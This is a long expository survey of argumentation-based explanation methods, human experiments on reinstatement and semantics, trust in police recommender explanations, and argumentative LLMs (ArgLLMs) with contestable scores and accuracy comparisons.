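Acceptance explanations include every accepted defender, so they can be long. To choose shorter ones, Borg and Bex adopted two criteria from Fan and Toni. An explanation is *smallest by count* if no other explanation has fewer arguments. It is *smallest by inclusion* if removing one or more of its arguments never leaves another explanation. Every explanation that is smallest by count is also smallest by inclusion, but the reverse is not always true.

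Suppose the bridge graph again includes a second reply to B, that the inspector was unqualified (G), followed by the objection about her licence (H) and the answer that it had expired (I). The sets {C, E} and {G, I, E} then each defend A. Both are smallest by inclusion, but only {C, E} is smallest by count. A council might still prefer {G, I, E} if checking a licence is easier than finding out what the inspectors looked at.

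However, neither criterion shortens the explanation under grounded semantics, which produces only one accepted set. A therefore has only one acceptance explanation, made up of C, E, G and I, so there is no smaller one to choose. Borg and Bex get shorter explanations by asking which arguments would be enough for A to be accepted.

A set of arguments is *sufficient* for a claim's acceptance if it is conflict-free, all its members are relevant to the claim, and together they defend the claim against all its attackers. Borg and Bex prove that every sufficient set is admissible, so it must also defend its own members. One of their examples wrongly counts a single reply as sufficient, even though an outside argument attacks the reply and the reply does not attack it back. Offering G and E without I in the bridge debate would be the same mistake, because it would leave the objection about the licence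 unanswered.

An argument is *necessary* for a claim if every admissible set containing the claim also contains that argument. In the original bridge graph, C and E are together sufficient and each is necessary. Adding G without H and I makes C unnecessary, because G also attacks B. E remains necessary because no other argument attacks D.

| Explanation of A | Original graph | With G as a second reply to B |
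|---|---|---|
| All accepted defenders | C, E | C, E, G |
| Smallest sufficient sets | C and E | C and E; or G and E |
| Necessary arguments | C, E | E |

Checking one sufficient set is enough to confirm the verdict, but someone who wants to overturn it should start with the necessary arguments, because refuting C would not change the verdict while G is in the graph. Similarly, under the police rules, if a seller gave a false location and also ran a false website, neither fact is necessary for deception, and correcting only one would leave the recommendation unchanged.

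A list of necessary arguments has two weaknesses. It would be empty if D also had a second reply, because no argument would then be necessary. It is also empty for a claim that nobody has attacked, so an empty list doesn't show whether a claim has several independent defences or has never been challenged.

The second weakness is that deleting a necessary argument does not always overturn the verdict. Suppose that G is instead a rumour that the inspection never took place, and that C, which comes from the inspection log, attacks it. G cannot defend itself against C, so every admissible set that contains A also contains C, and C is necessary. But deleting C removes G's only attacker. G then defends A against B, so A still wins. The only way to tell whether deleting an argument overturns the verdict is to recompute the verdict without it.

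For rejected claims, Borg and Bex do define necessity by deletion. An argument is necessary for the rejection if the claim is accepted under the semantics once that argument is removed. A set is sufficient for the rejection if accepting it would guarantee that the claim fails. Any direct attacker is sufficient by this definition, even a defeated one. In the graph without C's attack on B, D is sufficient for A's rejection although E defeats it. An explanation that cited D would give the council a reason that played no part in the result. B is a better explanation because it is both sufficient and necessary. But if two unanswered objections each defeat a claim, neither is necessary.

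### Why this verdict and not that one

People who ask why a claim won often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) calls the claim the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A contrastive explanation of an accepted fact contains the arguments that appear both in the fact's acceptance explanation and in the foil's non-acceptance explanation. If a council member asks why the verdict is to replace the bridge rather than to trust the inspection, the answer is C, and if she asks why the money should not go to schools, it is E.

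Their worked example is based on another police tool, which helps to identify fraudulent web shops. A complaint leads to an investigation, and if the investigation finds a suspicious web address, the shop counts as fraudulent. Withdrawing the complaint blocks the first step unless the police already know the owner. Registration with the chamber of commerce blocks the second step unless it was recently retracted. Someone may ask why a shop counts as fraudulent when registration would normally protect it. The contrastive explanation is that the registration was recently retracted. It leaves out the police's knowledge of the owner, because that fact responds to the withdrawn complaint.

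Borg and Bex changed the rules for this example, partly to make it more interesting and partly because the actual system cannot be published. An outsider can use the example to see how such explanations work, but not to check or dispute the rules the police apply.

A contrastive explanation is useful only if the fact and the foil are incompatible and linked by attacks. When the two explanations have no argument in common, the definition returns both. If the person names no foil, Borg and Bex suggest using all of the claim's direct attackers. For the bridge, this gives C and E again, so the contrast adds no information. The foil must also be an argument in the same graph, so the definition does not cover comparisons between cases, such as when a citizen asks why the police took up his neighbour's report but not his own.

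### Do explanations change what citizens do?

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, tested explanations on the public in two representative survey experiments in the Netherlands. A total of 1,722 people used a mock version of the fraud-report tool. The tool displayed the conclusion that their case was probably not criminal fraud and recommended against filing a report. Participants then decided whether to file one anyway.

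The first experiment, with 717 people, compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. A *procedural* explanation described how the algorithm reached its recommendation, a *rationale* explanation gave the reason for it in this case, and a combined version did both. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested a *directive* explanation, which gives instructions for getting the desired outcome. For the buyer of the bicycle, that might mean waiting until the five days are over and reporting again.

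Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that explanations in any form improved participants' trusting beliefs, trusting intentions and behaviour. For behaviour, Bex reports that 40–60% of participants without an explanation still filed a report, compared with 20–35% of those with one. In a conference abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, the research team describe the increase in trust as major and say that the type of explanation made little difference. Adding instructions had a "limited but real effect".

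Early announcements were more favourable to case-specific reasons. ALGOPOL (2021), the research project behind the experiments, reported that a rationale explanation substantially increased trust while a procedural one had only a small effect. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* adds that only 9.4% of participants given a case-specific reason went against the advice, well below the range Bex later gave. It also reports that 72% of the real tool's users who were advised not to file a report filed one anyway. The comparison with the control group is much better evidence of the effect than the drop from 72% to 9.4%, because participants were randomly chosen to receive an explanation. The 72% figure comes from people with real complaints, whereas the 9.4% figure comes from participants in a survey experiment.

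Based on the early results, the police asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the live tool's messages advising people not to file a report, so that each gave a specific reason. One reason was that the buyer had not waited long enough, and another was that the police system listed the web shop as trustworthy. A buyer can check the first reason against the date of payment but has to take the police's word for the second, although it may sound just as convincing.

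### Trust in advice that may be wrong

If the kind of explanation makes little difference, participants were probably not using the explanations to check the advice. Buyers can't tell from a description of how the algorithm works whether it got their own case right. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a recommendation more when they see that the government has tried to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a weak reason could reassure people nearly as well as a good one.

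The experiments cannot show whether this happens, because every participant received the same recommendation. Fewer people filing against the advice is an improvement if the advice is right, but over-trust if it is wrong. To distinguish these cases, some participants would need to receive wrong advice, for example that they had not waited long enough when they had paid ten days earlier. If the explanation helped participants check the advice, those given wrong advice would still file, while those given right advice would not. Experiments on other systems, covered later, do separate right from wrong AI answers.

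Suppose that the tool advises 1,000 people not to file a report and is wrong about 100 of them. Without an explanation, half of those advised correctly and half of those advised wrongly file anyway, giving 450 needless reports and 50 justified ones. If an explanation cuts filing to 30% in both groups, the police have 180 fewer needless reports to process, but 20 more victims give up. Researchers who measured only how many people followed the advice would count the explanation as a success.

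Such errors would also be hard to find afterwards, because a victim who accepts a plausible but wrong reason not to file leaves no official report to follow up. Filing despite the advice gives the police a chance to notice the mistake and is the citizen's simplest way of contesting the verdict, but the explanations made people less likely to do it.

The reasons could still be useful. The buyer knows best whether he paid and how long he waited, so he is well placed to notice if the tool has misread his story. A message listing the facts the tool had extracted would give him something definite to correct. The experiments tested whether people followed the advice, not whether they could spot such mistakes.

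Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *Just Like I Thought* tested a mock predictive policing system on police officers, who reacted differently from citizens. Explanations had no effect on the officers' trust, and they followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Doing so protects against wrong advice only when the officer's first judgement is right. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) studied how retired police officers and lay people responded to explanations from a predictive policing system. Combining text and visuals increased the retired officers' stated trust but did not improve decisions, and no form of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree. Neither study used argument graphs, but their results show that it is risky to treat a rise in trust as evidence of better oversight.

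Explanations can also improve a system even when citizens catch no errors. In the doctoral thesis summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, Nieuwenhuizen finds that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes because they have to show how they use them. When the police have to write out a reason for each of the fraud tool's negative recommendations, they have a chance to ask whether five days is the right waiting period, or how a shop gets onto the trustworthy list.

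## Experiments on whether people agree with the formal verdicts

Explaining a verdict by reinstatement convinces only readers who accept reinstatement. In the bridge debate, the dispute tree justifies replacing the bridge (A) by showing that the skipped cables (C) defeat the favourable inspection (B). A council member who thinks the inspection is still some reason not to replace the bridge can follow every step of the tree and remain unconvinced. Researchers, including Dung, have often supported formal argumentation by saying that it captures how people naturally argue. In their 2017 paper on turning arguments into prose, Cerutti and colleagues called the experiments on this claim up to then "far from conclusive".

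### How far a defeated argument recovers

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) ran the first test, reported in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They approached 20 people in offices and shopping malls in Dubai and gave them six sets of short arguments. In one set, argument A is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. B is the objection that the battery works because it was changed today, and C is the objection to B that nobody can have changed it today because the garage was closed. Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with B added, and finally with all three.

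Average confidence in A was 5.9 when A was presented alone, fell to 4.0 when B attacked it, and rose to 5.2 when C attacked B. C's attack restored a little under two thirds of the lost confidence. Grounded and preferred semantics both accept A outright once C has attacked B, just as they do when A is presented alone.

Part of the reason may be that readers did not consider B fully defeated by C. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 on its own and 4.1 after seeing C, where 4 means "as false as true". Someone who still gives B an even chance has good reason to keep some doubt about A. This remaining doubt resembles the partial reinstatement in DF-QuAD.

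Rahwan and colleagues suggested instead that hearing one objection, even an answered one, prompts people to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, which reports three online experiments with 130 people each. The first repeated the original design and again found incomplete recovery: average confidence in A was 5.61 when it was shown alone and 5.21 at the end. In the second, participants saw all three arguments at once, so that no objection would be unexpected, but the final rating was no higher, at 5.12. In the third, participants first read general rules, such as that a closed garage cannot change a battery. This raised confidence in A both before and after the attack, but the gap remained. Incomplete recovery is therefore fairly well established, though its cause is still unclear.

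Rahwan and colleagues concluded that software that argues with people may do better not to bring up an objection at all, even one it can answer. A dispute tree, by contrast, displays every objection to the claim. If they are right, a tree may leave readers less confident in a verdict than an explanation that omits the objections, although the tree gives them more to check.

*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports much less favourable results for reinstatement. In this preregistered experiment, 1,048 people in the UK and the US each rated three arguments on a scale from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). In one version, A was "It's not going to rain today", B pointed to the clouds as a sign of rain, and C replied that these were cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. To comply with reinstatement, a participant had to rate A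 above B, and C at least as high as A. Only 10.3% to 16.5% did so, depending on the group. In the rain example without a drawn graph, the defended argument, A, had the lowest average rating at 2.30, compared with 3.16 for B and 4.14 for C.

The two results are compatible because Rahwan and colleagues measured how A's rating changed, whereas Petrović and colleagues never showed A with B alone and so could not see whether C had helped it. Petrović and colleagues also point out that their A was a bare assertion, while B and C each gave a reason. Participants may have taken "strong" to mean "well supported" and rated A lower for that reason. Each person saw only one scenario, and the average participant finished in 100 seconds. Even so, the experiment gives reason for caution about explanations that consist only of defences, like the tree for the bridge, because readers may not regard "nobody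 has refuted this" as much of an argument.

### What readers add to the text

People also judge arguments by what they already know about the subject. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren gave each of 161 people one of eight short texts, which covered four topics in a basic and an extended version. In the basic versions, two speakers disagreed, and the formal verdict favoured the second as more trustworthy. In the political text, for example, a politician says that a region would be poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document to show that it would not. The extended versions added another argument, which changed the formal verdict to say that nobody could tell who was right. In the political text, this argument was that more recent research disputes the document.

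| Topic | Sided with the second speaker (basic text) | Said they could not tell (extended text) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Politics | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Buying a used car | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Romance | 68.8% | 16.0% |

Each percentage is the share of readers who agreed with the formal verdict. Most people agreed overall, but there were exceptions, and each text had only about 20 readers. The basic weather and car texts have the same formal structure, yet 45% of those who read the weather text said they could not tell, compared with 32% for the car text. One weather reader explained that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate," a reasonable argument that the formal version did not include.

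In the extended romance text, 48% sided with the first speaker and only 16% said they could not tell. Cerutti and colleagues suggest this is because the topic is subjective and personal, or because the extra argument worked differently from those in the other texts. Readers of the basic romance text mostly reached the formal verdict, but their median agreement that the second speaker was more trustworthy was only 2 on a 7-point scale, compared with 6.5 for the car text. Since the formal verdict depended on that trust, many of them must have reached it for some other reason, which a system could not detect by asking only whether they accepted the verdict.

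Prior beliefs also affected responses to Petrović and colleagues' other text, on whether natural water is healthier than water made in a laboratory. C's reply that the two are chemically identical averaged between 3.6 and 3.7, compared with 4.1 for the reply about cumulus clouds, although both replies had the same position in the graph.

### Which semantics comes closest

All the standard semantics give the same verdicts on a three-argument chain, so testing which one fits people best requires arguments that attack each other in loops. Rahwan and colleagues included one such pattern in a second study with 47 people. Argument A is that Cody cannot escape by flying, because Cody does not fly. B is that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. C is that Cody is a rabbit, and D is that Cody is a cat, so C and D both defeat B but contradict each other. Grounded semantics accepts none of the four. Preferred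 semantics accepts A, because A holds whether Cody is a rabbit or a cat. Participants' confidence in A recovered about as well as it did when only one argument defeated B, which favours preferred semantics.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used harder graphs. Their 61 students had to find buried treasure on an imaginary island where the islanders accused one another of being untrustworthy. The invented setting kept outside knowledge to a minimum. Each student worked on six of the twelve graphs, which had three to eight arguments each, with both the text and a drawing. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then marked each one "accept", "reject" or "undecided".

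Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of the final answers, preferred semantics 68.4%, and CF2 75.5%, the best score. CF2 is a less familiar semantics that does not require accepted arguments to be defended against every attack. When arguments attack each other in a loop, CF2 allows each way of accepting as many of them as possible without conflict. Suppose three witnesses each accuse the next of lying, in a circle, and all three contradict B. Grounded and preferred semantics leave everything undecided. CF2 accepts one witness at a time and rejects B, because B is contradicted in every case.

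Grounded semantics and CF2 nearly tied overall, but the students answered in two different ways. Under grounded semantics, 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" whenever an argument seemed problematic would match it at least 80% of the time without working out the answers. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers often broke rules common to all six semantics they tested. They classed 22 of the other 49 as following this simple strategy. CF2 predicted 79.8% of the remaining 27 students' answers, against 73.7% for preferred and 73.1% for grounded semantics. The comparison with grounded semantics, though not the one with preferred, is partly circular, because a student entered this group by giving a consistent answer that grounded semantics did not predict.

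*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), a later journal study by some of the same researchers, used simpler graphs and reused some earlier data. It also concluded that less well-known semantics predicted people's judgements better than the best-known ones. Its 130 students judged arguments on topics such as whether amylase is an enzyme. In the simple chain of three arguments, their individual answers about A did not differ significantly from an even spread across the three options, but after group discussion most accepted A. Someone reading an explanation alone is in the same position as these students before the discussion.

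People may also treat acceptance as a matter of degree when a graph allows several accepted sets. In *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren asked whether people find a conclusion more believable when more of the preferred sets contain it, and found that people tended to agree with a semantics based on this idea. A plain "undecided" would not show a person checking a verdict how many of the sets contain the conclusion.

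### What a drawn graph changes

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested whether people follow formal principles more closely when they see the arguments drawn as a graph. They recruited 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in argumentation theory and gave them all a short tutorial. In 16 tasks, the students rated arguments from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong); 57 saw the text with a graph and 41 saw only the text. The researchers checked the ratings against principles proposed for semantics that grade arguments.

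| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: unconnected arguments do not affect each other's ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity between tasks: graphs of the same shape get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Anonymity within a task: arguments in equivalent positions are equally strong | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence: an unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
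| Maximality: an unattacked argument gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

Compliance was higher with a graph on all 44 items, and significantly higher on 27. But some of these principles are questionable for someone checking a debate. In one task about tennis, nobody attacks the statement that the players' association should give young players more money, so the maximality principle requires readers to give it the top rating. A reader who disagrees with the statement has no reason to comply, and Vesic and colleagues themselves think the principle is too strong. DF-QuAD does not impose maximality, because an unattacked argument keeps its base score.

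The graph had its largest effect on anonymity between tasks, which requires people to ignore content. In one task, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and both contradict Roger, who says the painter had several. In another, two detectives disagree about the murder weapon, and both contradict a son who says his mother is innocent. The two graphs have the same shape, so under anonymity the ratings should follow the same pattern. A careful reader might still trust a detective more or less than a historian.

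Later work found a narrower benefit from showing people a graph. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two studies, the second of which only partly replicated the benefit and found that it did not extend to simple reinstatement. Petrović and colleagues, whose participants had no tutorial, also found that adding a graph made no significant difference to compliance with reinstatement, the pattern that dispute trees depend on. In the 2026 work, a brief tutorial did improve compliance with several principles, and drawing a graph helped people who weren't shown one. In the first study, the graph helped most among people who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind, who may need it least.

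### When the reader and the rule disagree

If people consistently reject what a semantics prescribes, the semantics may be wrong about good reasoning. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* therefore uses the experiments to find a rule that fits people's considered judgements, especially those they reach after discussion. On this reading, a council member who rejects a verdict gives the council a reason to examine the rule, and teaching her to follow the rule instead would remove a useful warning.

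Alternatively, the people may be wrong. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are generally poor at reasoning about probabilities, yet hardly anyone takes this as a refutation of probability theory. They argue that a theory of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, but may still depart from how people reason. If so, readers should use the graph to correct their own judgments, and the tutorial results are encouraging. The improvement after group discussion gives this interpretation some support, as does the fact that 12 students broke rules on which all six semantics agree.

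Neither reading applies if the participant has a different graph in mind. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that participants may have seen some of the attacks as mutual. In the example of Alex's car, B's claim that the battery was changed today and C's claim that it was not contradict each other. If B and C attack each other, preferred semantics no longer accepts A in every set, so a participant can stay doubtful without violating the semantics. The reader of the weather text who distrusted forecasts also changed the graph, by adding an argument. When an AI has judged a debate, this kind of disagreement is the most valuable, because it can expose a link that the language model drew wrongly or an argument it left out. A council member who disagrees with a verdict should therefore compare the graph with the debate before she questions the rule or her own judgement.

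A graph could make such disagreement rarer without making the verdicts better. Suppose that C comes from the log of a different bridge, but the language model has drawn it as an attack on B. A reader with only the transcript might notice the mix-up and go on trusting the inspection. A reader who has learned to follow the arrows would treat B as defeated and accept A. Vesic and colleagues' measure would rate the second reader's reasoning as better, because their experiment counts an answer as "correct" if it fits the principle. They chose types of attack that people find easy to understand, so that the graphs would match how participants read the text. The experiment therefore could not show whether a graph makes a wrong arrow easier or harder to notice.

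Asking people to draw the links before they see the system's graph might reduce this risk. Guillaume and colleagues had their students draw links, although they were not testing this as a safeguard. Working alone, the students drew 64% of the attacks that the theory predicted, and after discussion they drew 80%. When the theory predicted no attack, they correctly drew none about 80% of the time, both before and after discussion. A council could compare its members' drawings with the system's graph and check the differences against the transcript, but many of the differences would be the members' own mistakes.

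## ArgLLMs: contesting an argument's score

ArgLLMs (argumentative large language models) let a reader who finds a weak argument in a graph lower its score and recompute the verdict. Freedman and colleagues designed the method to check single claims, such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", and presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. One language model writes the arguments for both sides, so the method needs no debate transcript.

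### From a claim to a verdict

An ArgLLM first prompts the language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The prompt instructs the model to return "N/A" if it can't produce a valid and convincing argument. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these two arguments, for a total of seven arguments including the claim.

The next prompt asks the model for its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that an argument makes a compelling case for or against its target. The answer becomes the argument's base score. This score covers both whether the argument is true and how relevant it is to the target, so a user who sees 0.9 cannot tell which of the two lowered it. Other systems separate the two by giving each link its own weight, which a user can also contest.

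The claim also needs a base score. This is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that the claim is true, which the model gives without seeing the arguments. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and the ArgLLM returns "true" if that strength is above 0.5.

In the Kepler example, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim 0.75, so the verdict is "true". With a neutral starting score for the claim, DF-QuAD would give only 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.71 to reach 0.75. Most of its lead over the threshold therefore came from the model's initial confidence in the claim rather than from the two arguments, even though the same model called the claim false when asked directly.

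### Correcting a wrong "false"

Freedman and colleagues illustrate contestation with a claim from StrategyClaim, one of their three test sets. The language model Mixtral writes both arguments, an attacker and a supporter, and gives the attacker a score of 0.9. An earlier version of the paper, *Argumentative Large Language Models* (2024), lists the supporter's score as 0.7. The ArgLLM wrongly returns "false". When a user notices that the attacker's reasoning is fallacious and cuts its score to 0.5, the verdict changes to "true".

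If the claim starts at 0.5, its strength before the correction is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4. Afterwards it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. The verdict changes once the attacker's score drops below the supporter's 0.7. A user who lowered the flawed argument's score to 0.75 would leave the wrong verdict in place, while one who lowered it to 0.65 would correct it. Freedman and colleagues expect people's scores for the same argument to vary a lot, so two users who agree about the fallacy could end up with different verdicts.

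The effect of the correction also depends on the claim's base score. If the model had given the claim a base score of 0.3, the same cut would raise its strength only to 0.44, and the verdict would remain "false". Even after correcting the real mistake in the arguments, the user would still have to raise the claim's base score to change the verdict.

The earlier version of the paper gives two more ways to turn a "false" into a "true". The user can add a second supporting argument, or add information to an existing one, which raises its score. All of these are worked examples, and Freedman and colleagues list an experiment with users as future work. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web application for the method that displays the graph, lets users contest mistakes, and can draw on trusted external sources.

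### Two guarantees about direction

A chatbot that is told one of its reasons is wrong may not change its answer accordingly. It may agree and still repeat its verdict. Freedman and colleagues define two properties that rule this out for a semantics and prove that DF-QuAD has both.

Under the definitions, an argument is *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd. In the bridge graph, the inspection (B) and the schools (D) are con because each attacks the claim directly. The skipped cables (C) and the earmarked money (E) are pro because each path contains two attacks. The snapped cables (F) are also pro because their path contains none.

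- *Base score contestability*: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- *Argument relation contestability*: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

The same holds in reverse for lowering scores and removing arguments.

The proof traces the effect of a change in base score along the path to the claim. Under DF-QuAD, raising an argument's base score never makes that argument weaker. A stronger supporter never weakens its target, and a stronger attacker never strengthens it. The change therefore keeps its direction at every support link and reverses it at every attack. An even number of reversals restores the original direction, so raising C's base score never weakens A. The second property follows from the first because an argument with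 a base score of 0 has no effect, so adding an argument with a score of 0.6 is the same as raising its score from 0 to 0.6.

The proof assumes that each argument has exactly one path to the claim. ArgLLMs always build graphs of this shape, but people in a debate often make one point that bears on several others. Suppose somebody objects that the city's records are unreliable, and this objection has a score of 0.5 and attacks both B and E. It helps A by weakening the inspection and harms A by weakening the earmark. Adding the objection to the original bridge graph lowers A from 0.672 to 0.614. If C is missing from the graph, adding the objection raises A from 0.42 to 0.515 and turns a defeat into a win. A user could not know in advance whether her edit would help or harm A.

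### Edits that change nothing

Both properties are weak inequalities, so they guarantee that an edit never moves the claim's score the wrong way, but not that it moves the score at all. If the model had given C a score of 1, for example, DF-QuAD would reduce B to 0 whatever B's base score was. A council member who trusts the inspectors could then raise B's base score from 0.8 to 1, and A would stay at exactly 0.7.

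Under the quadratic energy semantics, this edit does lower A's strength, from 0.484 to 0.464. In the supplement to their paper, Freedman and colleagues state strict versions of the two properties, in which the claim's strength must change unless it is already 1. They report that the quadratic energy semantics satisfies them and DF-QuAD does not. But strengthening a supporter can still have no effect under the quadratic energy semantics, because a claim that starts at 0 stays at 0 until support outweighs attack.

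The difference between the two semantics matters less in practice than it seems. If every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1, DF-QuAD also changes the claim's score whenever another score changes. A designer could get the strict guarantee by keeping every score, including the claim's, between 0.01 and 0.99. But the change can be too small to help the council member. With C at 0.99, raising B from 0.8 to 1 lowers A only from 0.6972 to 0.6965. In the paper's tests, the quadratic energy semantics was about as accurate as DF-QuAD or slightly less accurate.

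Many edits noticeably change A's strength without changing the verdict. If a council member considers the report of skipped cables no more reliable than a coin toss and cuts C from 0.9 to 0.5, A falls to 0.56 and still wins. A loses only if the pooled attack from B and D exceeds F's support of 0.7. This requires B's strength to be above 0.571, which happens only when C's score is below about 0.286. She may be right about C and the verdict may still be right, because A can win without C being very reliable. She can learn this only by trying different scores, because the graph shows C's score but not the score below which A would lose.

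### How much the arguments contribute

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, another strategic reasoning, and the third medical exam questions. They ran seven language models on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only, making 22 tests in total. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy levels are outdated, but the differences between the methods are still informative.

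| How the system reached its verdict | GPT-4o on medical claims | Average of all 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| ArgLLM starting from the model's confidence, two arguments | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The same with six arguments | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| ArgLLM starting from 0.5, two arguments | 0.74 | 0.61 |
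| The same with six arguments | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with the other methods and add a faithful explanation. This holds for the versions that start from the model's confidence in the claim. But with GPT-4o, that confidence alone is right 82% of the time, and adding two arguments raises accuracy by only one percentage point. Averaged over all the tests, the arguments make almost no difference. When the claim starts at 0.5, so the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy drops by about five points on average and by seven to nine points with GPT-4o.

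Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the base score, which the graph does not explain. A claim with a base score of 0.9 comes out "true" unless the pooled attack exceeds the pooled support by more than 0.44. If a user finds the two arguments evenly matched, only the 0.9 explains why the verdict is "true". She can change that score, but that replaces one unexplained opinion with another. Starting at 0.5 gives her a verdict that the arguments do explain, but more verdicts are wrong.

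However, the earlier version of the paper also measured how well each method ranked true claims above false ones. Starting from the model's confidence and adding two arguments improved the ranking in nine of twelve comparisons, mostly by a small margin. A neutral start also did slightly better than the model's own estimate in the simplest set-up of *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), which used an ArgLLM with the newer model gpt-oss-20b. That paper tested a different task, decision support, and the effect of a neutral start may well depend on the task and the model.

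### Where the arguments' scores come from

The arguments' scores are also hard to explain. While choosing their prompts, Freedman and colleagues tried several wordings of the scoring question on 200 claims about common misconceptions. With the model Mistral and a neutral start, one change of wording raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.615, although the prompt for writing the arguments stayed the same. A user of the finished system would see only the scores and could not tell that another wording would have changed them.

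Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, looked for a better source of scores. They compared the original method, asking the model for a number, with three that have the model generate ten samples and infer its confidence from how far the samples agree in meaning. One of these, *semantic entropy*, groups samples that mean the same thing and treats a wide spread across the groups as doubt. The comparison covered 36 configurations, combining three models, three sets of claims and four versions of the ArgLLM.

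Asking for a number was the most accurate method in 25 of them, and in the other 11 it was not significantly worse than the best. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agreement is hard to measure in long, contentious texts. They also caution that the models were small, that they ran each configuration only once, and that their way of converting the other methods' results into scores probably put those methods at a disadvantage. Repetition has another weakness as a measure of quality, because a model can produce the same bad argument ten times.

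One of their results shows that the argument scores may matter little once the claim has a score of its own. With the model Gemma 2 and two arguments per claim, scoring the arguments by semantic entropy gave an accuracy of 0.516 on the common misconceptions when the claim started from a neutral score, barely better than guessing. When the claim started from the model's confidence, accuracy rose to 0.746, the highest of the four scoring methods. A user of that system would have seen argument scores with almost no connection to the truth, alongside verdicts that were right about three times out of four. Correcting the scores might have made the explanation more sensible without making the verdicts more accurate.

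Zhou and colleagues also found a flaw in the prompt for writing arguments. Even for attacks, the original prompt instructed the model to respond only if there was some chance that the claim was *true*. If the model judged the claim to be certainly false, it could therefore return "N/A" when it should have produced a strong attack. The user would then have seen a claim with no attacker, as if there were no possible objection to it. Zhou and colleagues corrected the wording.

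### The November 2026 comparison

In the most recent comparison, the debate tests described earlier, Han and colleagues found that ArgLLM did much worse than both the language model's direct answer and their own speaker-based method, Qnt-Arg. However, they used the version of ArgLLM with a neutral start, which had been the less accurate version in the original tests.

The starting score does not explain the whole gap between ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg. When Han and colleagues gave Qnt-Arg a neutral start and merged the scores for arguments and links into one, as ArgLLM does, it was still right 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for ArgLLM at the same depth. Both used DF-QuAD, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the arguments. Qnt-Arg has more of them, and they follow what the speakers said.

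They also ran tests on claims that a system has to check against ten passages retrieved from the web or a collection of documents. For this task they designed a second method, Qlt-Arg, which treats each passage as an argument. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and grounded semantics determines which passages to accept. A language model then reads all the passages, with their scores and the list of accepted ones, and gives the answer.

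One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the tear to vomiting. A language model that read the passages without the graph answered "yes". In the graph, the article scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article defeated the headline. With the graph, the same model correctly answered "no".

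Han and colleagues found that no method was best on every task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the debates and on three sets of claims with retrieved passages.

| Method | Debates | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the material and answers | 74.4 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Decision model reads the material and answers | 77.0 | 76.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
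| Qnt-Arg | 78.4 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
| Qlt-Arg | 75.4 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 82.0 |

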